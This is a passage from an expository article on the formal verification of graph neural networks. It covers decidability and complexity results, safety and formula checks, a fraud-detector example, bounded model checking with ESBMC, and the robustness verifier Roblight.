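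- To put a 4 in front, add 4 and divide by 10, which gives 0.4352111….
- To remove the 3, multiply by 10 and subtract 3, which gives 0.52111….
- If we try to remove a 4 instead, the result is −0.47888…. All valid fractions lie between 1/9 and 8/9, so the network can detect the mistake.

A step of the machine thus becomes one of a few sets of linear conditions, which a network with truncated ReLU can check.

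A run may have exponentially many steps, but information travels only one edge per layer. If the configurations formed a chain, the network would need exponentially many layers to check them all. The proof arranges them in a binary tree instead. Each node's label stores the first and last configuration of a section of the run, and its two children store the two halves. A run of eight steps looks like this:

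| Level | Sections stored in the labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | c₀ to c₈ |
| 1 | c₀ to c₄, c₄ to c₈ |
| 2 | c₀ to c₂, c₂ to c₄, c₄ to c₆, c₆ to c₈ |
| 3 | c₀ to c₁, c₁ to c₂, and so on up to c₇ to c₈ |

Each inner node checks that its left child has the same beginning as it does, that its right child has the same end, and that the left child's end matches the right child's beginning. Each leaf checks a single step of the machine. The root also checks that c₀ is the correct starting configuration and that the last configuration is accepting. Every node has at most three neighbours (its parent and two children).

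A node receives only the sum of its neighbours' labels, which could mix up the two children. To prevent this, every label has a separate block of numbers for each level and for left and right children. A node fills in only its own block and sets the others to 0, so the children's data stay separate in the sum. Each node then computes an error between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when its checks succeed. In the following layers, nodes add their neighbours' errors to their own and truncate the result at 1. Errors can't cancel because they are never negative. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only about a hundred such layers, and the network accepts the root if no error has reached it.

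Sälzer declares that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, proposed the idea for this proof and helped check the mathematical arguments.

The labels make the problem hard because a single fraction can encode an exponentially long tape. If the labels come from a fixed finite set, such as a set of colours, the degree-bounded existence question is in PSPACE, because a search can again keep only one branch of the tree in memory.

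### The universal question with few neighbours

Whether an algorithm exists for the universal question depends on the choice of labels. Suppose first that the labels are colours and each node has at most d neighbours. The numbers in a ReLU network then have polynomially many digits, so there are at most exponentially many histories. We can count edges from both ends, as in the algorithm for GP², with one unknown for each accepting history and each combination of at most d neighbours that produces it. A solution in fractions is again enough, so the universal question is in EXP, even for ReLU networks that sum in both directions. This doesn't contradict the undecidability proof for ReLU, because that proof represents a counter's value by a node's number of neighbours, which is limited here.

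With arbitrary fractions as labels, a node can store the value of a counter directly. The run of a two-counter machine then fits on a directed cycle, where every node has one out-neighbour and one in-neighbour. Each label contains the current instruction, the two counters and a clock. The network accepts a node if it has exactly one out-neighbour and that out-neighbour stores the right label:

- After any instruction except HALT, it must store the machine's next configuration, with the clock one higher.
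- After HALT, it must store the first configuration, (1; 0, 0), with the clock at 0.

If the machine halts, its run forms a cycle on which the network accepts every node. The earlier three-instruction machine gives a cycle of three nodes with the configurations (1; 0, 0), (2; 1, 0) and (3; 0, 0) and the clock values 0, 1 and 2. Conversely, suppose the network accepts every node of a finite graph. If we follow the edges from any node, we reach a HALT node, because the clock can't rise forever. The next node stores the first configuration, and from there the labels record the machine's run. The clock can't rise forever here either, so the machine halts.

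The first layer can compare the labels before truncation, because each condition is a linear equation or inequality. The last layer detects arbitrarily small errors by outputting TrReLU(1/2 − total error), which reaches the threshold only if the total error is 0. The universal question is therefore undecidable when labels can be fractions, even for outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU.

The same idea works on undirected graphs of degree 2. Each label also records the node's position modulo 3, in separate blocks as in Sälzer's tree, to distinguish the next neighbour from the previous one. Repeating the run three times around the cycle makes its length a multiple of 3, so the positions stay consistent. The existence question remains decidable here because a node's output depends on only L steps of the cycle.

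Sälzer and Lange use a similar clock in a proof about networks that classify a whole graph by adding up the final numbers of all its nodes. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Its input is a list of pairs of words, such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb). The task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined in order, spell the same text as their second words. In this example, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 works because both spell aabbaaabb.

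Two chains of nodes represent the two rows, with one letter per node, and further edges mark where each word begins. Numbers that rise along a chain prevent it from closing into a loop. The network checks each node's surroundings and adds up the errors across all nodes. No algorithm can decide whether such a network ever outputs 0, even if no node has more than four neighbours. Limiting the degree therefore restores decidability when the network classifies a single node, but not when it classifies the whole graph.

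The authors add that verifying a GNN's output for a single node becomes undecidable again if the specification can require that node to have edges to all others. Such a node can collect errors from the whole graph, and its degree can't have a fixed limit because it grows with the graph.

### Networks without negative weights

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) restricts the weights instead of the graphs. In a *monotonic* network, no weight is negative, though biases may be. The activation function never decreases, never outputs a negative number and has no upper limit. This allows ReLU but rules out truncated ReLU, which has an upper limit. Each layer may take the sum of the out-neighbours' numbers, their maximum, or the sum of the k largest. N1 isn't monotonic, because it subtracts the node's own redness.

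The paper translates every monotonic network into Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Take the network with weight 1/6 again, now with ReLU. The corresponding rule is

$$\mathrm{red}(y_1)\wedge\mathrm{red}(y_2)\wedge\mathrm{red}(y_3)\wedge x\to y_1\wedge x\to y_2\wedge x\to y_3\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{accept}(x),$$

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ must be different nodes. A rule mentions a fixed number of nodes, but a ReLU network can add up any number of neighbours. The translation works because, without negative weights, extra neighbours can only help a node reach the threshold. For each layer, the paper computes a *capacity*, a number of neighbours beyond which the final answer can't change. In the example, the capacity is 1 divided by the weight 1/6, so the six largest values are enough, though three would do. Sälzer notes that the translation makes the existence question decidable.

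A more direct argument settles both questions. Suppose a monotonic network accepts some node of a graph. If we give every node all the colours and add all missing edges, including one from each node to itself, no number in the calculation falls, so the network still accepts that node. All nodes now look the same, so it accepts them all. A monotonic network is therefore universally satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable.

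For ReLU networks that take sums, this also gives a fast algorithm. In the full graph with m nodes, each node sums m identical lists, so after each layer the node's numbers are polynomials in m, once m is large enough. The algorithm computes these polynomials layer by layer and replaces a polynomial by 0 if it isn't positive for large m. The network is satisfiable exactly when its final polynomial is at least 1/2 for large m. The polynomials have degree at most L and their coefficients have polynomially many digits, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

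For example, let layer 1 compute ReLU(R − 5), where R is the number of red out-neighbours, and let layer 2 sum these values over the out-neighbours and subtract 100. In the full graph, layer 1 gives m − 5 and layer 2 gives m(m − 5) − 100. This is −16 for m = 12 and 4 for m = 13, so thirteen nodes are enough for the network to accept the whole graph.

Running a monotonic network once, on a graph of one node with no colours or edges, decides the remaining two patterns, ∀G ∃v and ∀G ∀v. This node gets the smallest numbers that any node can get. If the network accepts it, the network accepts every node of every graph. If not, this graph is a counterexample to both properties.

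## What can the answers tell a designer, and what can tools check today?

An unsatisfiable network never gives its label to any node of any graph. In a trained classifier, this points to a serious fault, such as a bias so negative that no input can offset it. Learning that a network is satisfiable is rarely informative, because the designer has usually already seen it accept a node in the test data. Checking satisfiability is more useful when the designer first combines the network with a pattern it should never accept.

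### Building a safety check

Take Sälzer's requirement again, that a network never accepts a red node with more than three blue neighbours. Let N8 be a one-layer network for undirected graphs that computes

$$y=\mathrm{TrReLU}\Big(1-\frac{B}{6}+\frac{G}{6}\Big),$$

where B and G are the numbers of blue and green neighbours. A node with four blue neighbours and no green ones gets 1/3, so N8 rejects it, and further blue neighbours only lower the value. A designer who tests N8 on graphs without green nodes will never see a violation.

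The combined test is a network with three layers:

1. Layer 1 keeps the node's redness r. It also computes y and b = TrReLU(B − 3), which is 1 if the node has at least four blue neighbours and 0 otherwise.
2. Layer 2 keeps r and b, and rounds y to a yes or no with a = TrReLU(12y − 5). Since y is a multiple of 1/6, a is 1 if y is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise.
3. Layer 3 outputs TrReLU(r + b + a − 2), which is 1 only if r, b and a are all 1.

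This network is satisfiable. If a red node has four blue neighbours and one green one, then y = 1 − 4/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, so r, b and a are all 1. The green neighbour cancels the effect of one blue neighbour. The witness has six nodes, and the designer can add graphs like it to the training data.

The designer can also build the rule into the network without retraining. To do this, the designer computes v = TrReLU(r + b − 1), which is 1 at exactly the forbidden nodes, and replaces the output with TrReLU(a − v). The new network accepts no forbidden node and agrees with N8 everywhere else. The same repair works for any rule that a network of the same family can test, but the designer has to think of the rule first.

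### Comparing a network with a formula

Let φ be a formula that describes nodes. A designer can compare a network N with φ in the same four ways as with the earlier rule about tuba players. Chernobrovkin and colleagues call three of them sufficiency, necessity and consistency, and Schwarzentruber also lists the fourth, equivalence. Each comparison reduces to the existence question for a combined network.

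| Task | Example | The combined network accepts a node if | The property holds if this network is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | N classifies every power plant with over a thousand users as essential. | φ holds and N rejects | unsatisfiable |
| Necessity | Every power plant that N classifies as essential has at least three substations. | N accepts and φ fails | unsatisfiable |
| Consistency | N can classify a wind farm with a capacity below 12 MW as essential. | N accepts and φ holds | satisfiable |
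| Equivalence | N accepts exactly the nodes that satisfy φ. | exactly one of the two holds | unsatisfiable |

The designer builds the combined network by translating φ into a network, running it side by side with N and joining the two answers. Schwarzentruber relates sufficiency to Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct. A Hoare logic statement consists of a condition on the input, a program and a condition on the output. Here, the statement is that if φ holds for the input, then N outputs yes.

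A consistency check can reveal that a network has learned too narrow a concept. Chernobrovkin and colleagues imagine a network that should recognise dogs in a graph of people, animals, legs and furs. A necessity check tests whether it accepts only animals. A consistency check tests whether it can accept a node with at most three legs, since three-legged dogs exist. If it can't, the network treats a typical feature of dogs as essential. Passing the check shows only that the network accepts at least one such node, and it may still reject most three-legged dogs.

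The formula can also contain mistakes. In another example, the text describes a community in which animals outnumber humans by more than two to one and at least six animals have no owner. The printed formula also allows a ratio of exactly two to one and as few as five ownerless animals. A community with exactly five ownerless animals can therefore satisfy the formula without matching the text, and a verifier would check the formula.

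The formula can also make the problem harder. If N and φ are both local, so is the combined network. But the formula about the community counts nodes in the whole graph, so the combined network needs a global readout even if N has none. For outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU, adding this readout raises the problem's complexity from PSPACE to NEXP.

### A fraud detector that always finds someone

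Suppose a bank uses a network to flag suspicious accounts. The nodes are accounts, and an edge u→v means u has paid v. Let d_in be the number of accounts that have paid a given account, and d_out the number it has paid. The designer wants to catch accounts that collect money from many others and pass it on to few, so the network N9 flags an account if d_in is at least 1 and at least as large as d_out.

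As in N4, the first layer gives every node the number 1 so that later sums count neighbours. Layer 2 computes s = TrReLU(d_in) and t = TrReLU(d_in − d_out + 1), and layer 3 outputs f = TrReLU(s + t − 1).

For N9 itself, the universal question is whether there is a graph in which every account is suspicious. There is, for example a graph of two accounts that have paid each other. The bank may find this acceptable, since everyone in a small ring of fraudsters should be flagged.

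The universal question for the complement network is whether there is a graph in which N9 raises no alarm. If the answer is no, every possible graph contains a flagged account, even if all its users are innocent. For N9 the answer is yes, but only for the trivial reason that it raises no alarm in a graph consisting of a single account that has never made or received a payment.

To rule out this witness, the designer can require every account to have taken part in at least one payment. The network under test now also computes c = TrReLU(d_in + d_out) and outputs TrReLU(c − f). It accepts an account if the account has taken part in a payment and N9 doesn't flag it.

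The answer to the universal question is now no. Suppose N9 flagged nobody in such a graph. An account that nobody has paid must have paid someone, because it has taken part in a payment. Any other account must have paid more accounts than have paid it, or N9 would flag it. So d_out would be larger than d_in at every account, which is impossible in a finite graph by the edge count from N4.

The proof shows that N9 would raise an alarm even in a graph with no fraud. Test data could not have established this. If N9 raised an alarm in every test graph, the designer would still have to wonder whether each of those graphs really contained fraud.

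How much this matters depends on the use. A "no" means that every honest graph has at least one false alarm, but a graph may have only one. For example, if a million customers have each paid the same shop and there are no other payments, N9 flags only the shop.

### Which side conditions keep the question decidable

A single node without edges is often a witness for the universal question, so it is worth running a local network on all one-node graphs before starting an exponential-time algorithm. With ten colours there are 2,048 such graphs, because each of the 1,024 colour combinations can occur with or without an edge from the node to itself. If the network accepts any of them, the answer is yes, and the designer needs side conditions to learn more.

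For a local network with truncated ReLU, the effect depends on the kind of condition.

| Side condition | Effect on the universal question |
|---|---|
| Every node passes a local check, such as having at least one payment. | The check becomes part of the network, and the question stays in EXP. |
| The graph contains at least one node of a certain kind, such as a business account. | GP² can express this, and the question stays in EXP. |
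| The graph has at least m nodes. | The answer never changes. |
| The graph is connected. | The answer never changes. |
| The graph has at most m nodes, with m in unary. | The question is in NP. |
| Counts over the whole graph satisfy a linear inequality. | The question is in NEXP for outgoing-only networks. On undirected graphs it is decidable. |

Requiring a minimum size or connectedness alone does not change the answer, because separate copies of a universal witness form a larger one, and each connected piece of a universal witness is also a universal witness. Requiring both can change it. For example, a network that accepts only nodes without edges has witnesses with a thousand nodes and a connected witness with one node, but no connected witness with a thousand nodes.

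Side conditions also affect safety checks. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a network accepts some forbidden atom in a molecule where no carbon atom has more than four neighbours. This combines satisfiability and universal satisfiability, because the network only has to accept one such atom, but the limit applies to every carbon atom. GP² can express the combination, so the problem remains decidable for local networks with truncated ReLU, but its complexity rises from PSPACE-complete to EXP-complete.

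For local, outgoing-only networks with ReLU, requiring every node to meet a condition also turns a decidable problem into an undecidable one. Universal satisfiability is the special case where the condition is that the network accepts the node.

Quantized, outgoing-only networks with a global readout are more convenient here. The logic of Chernobrovkin and colleagues has an operator for "φ holds at every node", which they translate into ordinary network arithmetic. Each node where φ fails contributes a negative number to a global sum, and every other node contributes 0, so the sum is at least 0 only if φ holds everywhere. The universal question, with any side conditions written in this logic, is therefore a single satisfiability test, which is in NEXP.

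The paper also explains how to limit the number of out-neighbours to d, by adding one constraint for each Hintikka set to the list of constraints. The number format restricts which numbers a condition can use. With saturating 8-bit integers, a count stops at 127, so no formula can directly require a thousand business accounts.

### Odd witnesses, rare cases and rounding

A witness may not resemble the real data. Chernobrovkin and colleagues trained their networks on random graphs in which every node has exactly one of five colours. A satisfiability algorithm can also return a graph in which a node has all five colours or none, and the network's behaviour on such a node is of no practical interest. Requiring exactly one colour per node rules this out, and this condition can be checked locally. Realistic degrees, communities or payment histories are much harder to describe in a formula.

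A yes answer also doesn't show how often the pattern occurs. Suppose a network with 40 colours makes a mistake on just one of the 2⁴⁰ colour combinations. If all combinations are equally common, testing a million random nodes has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake. The answer is yes for this network and also for one that makes a mistake on every second node. To find out how common a mistake is, the designer still has to run the network on real data.

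A correct proof may not apply to the program the designer deploys. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a node adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. With a threshold of 100.5, the network accepts or rejects the same node depending on the order of its neighbours. The theorem of Chernobrovkin and colleagues covers only programs that sort the neighbours by value before adding.

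The theorem also assumes that the whole calculation uses one number format, but the software in the accuracy experiments stores weights as 8-bit integers and passes values between operations as floating-point numbers. For the proof to cover a product, the designer has to implement the arithmetic that the proof assumes or verify the actual code.

### Checking small graphs with a program verifier

As Sälzer points out, any verifier that always stops with the right answer decides the problem it works on, so the complexity results apply to it. Practical tools therefore restrict the problem. Chernobrovkin and colleagues limit the number of nodes and use ESBMC, an existing tool for checking C programs. ESBMC translates a program and a condition into a large formula. A second program, an SMT solver, then searches for inputs that violate the condition.

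Their prototype works as follows:

1. It reads the weights from a saved model.
2. It writes a C program that runs the network on a graph with a fixed number of nodes and unknown edges and features.
3. It adds the conditions on the input and output to the program.
4. ESBMC searches for a graph that meets the input conditions and violates the output condition.

The translation has to match the code that trained the network, including details missing from the mathematical description. That code used three bias vectors per layer instead of one, and it rescaled each number x after the activation function. The rescaling formula contains a square root, which SMT solvers handle badly. But the formula's parameters are fixed after training, so the prototype computes two constants a and c in advance and replaces the formula with a·x + c.

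The solver can represent ReLU and truncated ReLU exactly, because each consists of a few linear cases. Activation functions that use exponentials, such as the sigmoid, would need approximations. The networks were also limited to between two and five numbers per node to keep the formulas manageable.

They first measured how long the prototype took to solve the existence question for a small test network with three layers and three numbers per node.

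| Nodes | Possible sets of edges | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.576 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 10.406 |
| 6 | 68,719,476,736 | 32.667 |

Going from five to six nodes multiplies the number of edge sets by 2,048 but only about triples the solver's running time, so the solver doesn't try the graphs one by one.

A trained network was much harder to check, although it had only one layer and two numbers per node. ESBMC took 16.8 seconds for one node and 5,421 seconds (about an hour and a half) for two. The paper attributes the rise to the new unknowns that each node adds and the separate cases for each ReLU. Two measurements can't establish a growth rate, though the paper calls the growth exponential. The measurements do show that this method is far from handling graphs the size of the training graphs, which had 40 to 50 nodes.

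The graphs' small size also limits the check to finding nodes that the network wrongly accepts, never nodes that it wrongly rejects. The authors trained their networks on three rules. Under the simplest rule, a node is positive if the graph contains between 8 and 10 blue nodes to which it has no edge. The other two rules need at least 10 nodes of a certain kind, so under all three, a graph with one or two nodes has no positive nodes.

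The same approach could test universal satisfiability for small graphs. The C program already computes the final numbers of all nodes, so the condition would only have to cover every node instead of one marked node.

### Robustness: one graph and a few changed edges

A robustness verifier starts from a real graph and checks whether a small change could alter the network's answer at a given node. This avoids the problem of odd witnesses, since every witness differs from the real graph by only a few edges. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents one such verifier, Roblight. The same three researchers proved many of the decidability results for networks on arbitrary graphs.

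The input is a network, a graph, a node, a set of *fragile* edges that an attacker may add or delete, and a *budget*, which is the largest number of changes allowed. A local budget can also limit the changes at each node. The colours and other features stay fixed. The networks in the paper sort nodes into several classes by computing one final number per class for each node and choosing the class with the largest number. A node is *robust* if no permitted set of changes alters its class.

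This problem is decidable even with ReLU, because there are only finitely many graphs to try. With four layers, only edges within four steps of the node matter, so there are far fewer graphs to try than the size of the whole graph suggests. If every node has two in-neighbours and the network sums over in-neighbours, at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 edges matter. There are about 53 million ways to delete at most ten of them. Finding an attack is still NP-complete, even for a fixed network, so a good verifier has to rule out many graphs at once.

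Roblight starts with all fragile edges undecided and repeats three steps:

1. It runs the network on the current graph, leaving every undecided edge as it is in the original. If the class has changed, it has found an attack.
2. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number at every node, which hold however the undecided edges turn out. If these bounds guarantee that the original class wins, it abandons this branch of the search.
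3. Otherwise, it picks an undecided edge and considers both possibilities. Changing the edge uses up one unit of the budget.

The earlier network gives each red neighbour a weight of 1/6. Suppose a node has five red neighbours, all five edges are fragile, and the attacker can only delete edges. With a budget of two, at least three neighbours remain, so the total is at least 3/6, and step 2 proves that the network still accepts. With a budget of three, the lower bound is 2/6, so step 2 is inconclusive. Roblight then deletes edges one at a time, and step 1 finds the attack after the third deletion.

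The first two steps take polynomial time, but step 3 can double the number of remaining cases. With k fragile edges, the search needs up to 2^(k+1) − 1 rounds. In one set of tests on Cora, a graph of scientific papers and citations, the search averaged about 2^(0.29·(k+1)) rounds for networks with sums. With 30 fragile edges, this formula gives about 500 rounds, compared with a maximum of about two billion.

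Several improvements speed up the search. Roblight decides the edges closest to the node first, because they affect its class most. After each decision, it recomputes only the numbers that can have changed. It also multiplies by the weights before adding up the neighbours, which gives tighter bounds. For example, suppose a layer subtracts a neighbour's second number from its first, and both are 1. The neighbour then contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. If the tool bounded the two sums separately, each could be 0 or 1, so the difference would seem to range from −1 to 1.

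On the Cora problems that all versions of the tool could solve, the average time for networks with sums was 0.002 seconds with the improvements and 5.1 seconds without them. One refinement, which uses the remaining budget to tighten the bounds as in the five-neighbour example, made almost no difference to the running time.

### How Roblight compares with other exact tools

Lu and colleagues compared Roblight with two other exact verifiers, GNNev and SCIP-MPNN. Both translate the problem into a mixed-integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a system of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The tests used four-layer networks and allowed only deletions. Each tool had 300 seconds to check a node with a budget of 1, 2, 5 or 10.

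SCIP-MPNN handles only sum aggregation and a weaker form of robustness, in which the attacker aims for one particular class. The table shows how many problems of this form each tool solved and its average time per solved problem.

| Graph | Nodes | Problems | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.36 s) | 7,509 (27.1 s) | 8,912 (53.6 s) |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.13 s) | 12,193 (14.7 s) | 12,935 (13.1 s) |
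| Cornell | 183 | 732 | 732 (0.01 s) | 627 (15.7 s) | 691 (25.9 s) |
| Texas | 183 | 732 | 731 (0.72 s) | 611 (14.2 s) | 650 (26.5 s) |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 1,004 | 992 (1.17 s) | 768 (18.3 s) | 844 (38.9 s) |

The average times leave out problems that a tool failed to solve within the time limit, so they make the slower tools look faster than they are. When the attacker may aim for any class, Roblight solved 10,826 of the Cora problems, averaging 0.22 seconds each, and GNNev solved 8,122, averaging 23.3 seconds each.

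Roblight is fastest when an attack exists, because running the network on a few changed graphs often finds one. The other two tools tend to be faster on robust nodes. Lu and colleagues attribute Roblight's advantage to its use of the network's layered structure, which isn't available to a general-purpose solver.

Roblight can also compute a node's *robustness radius*, the largest budget at which no attack exists. For the Cora network with sums, 580 of the 2,708 nodes had radius 0, so deleting one well-chosen edge changes their class. Another 664 had a radius between 1 and 7. The tool reported 1,447 nodes as robust and timed out on the other 17.

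These results concern the network's own predictions, which may be wrong. A network that puts every node in the same class is perfectly robust but useless. Sometimes the class should change, for instance if the deleted edge was the only evidence for it. The results also apply only to the graph tested, so a bank would have to repeat the check as each day's payments change the graph.

The same search could answer a limited form of the universal question about a real graph, such as whether deleting at most ten payments could remove every alarm a fraud detector raises. Step 1 would look for a graph without alarms, and step 2 would abandon a branch as soon as the bounds guarantee an alarm at some account. But the tool could no longer ignore distant edges, because every account matters. Lu and colleagues faced this problem when they extended Roblight to networks that classify whole graphs. These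 networks add up the final numbers of all nodes, so the tool has to keep updating the bounds for every node.
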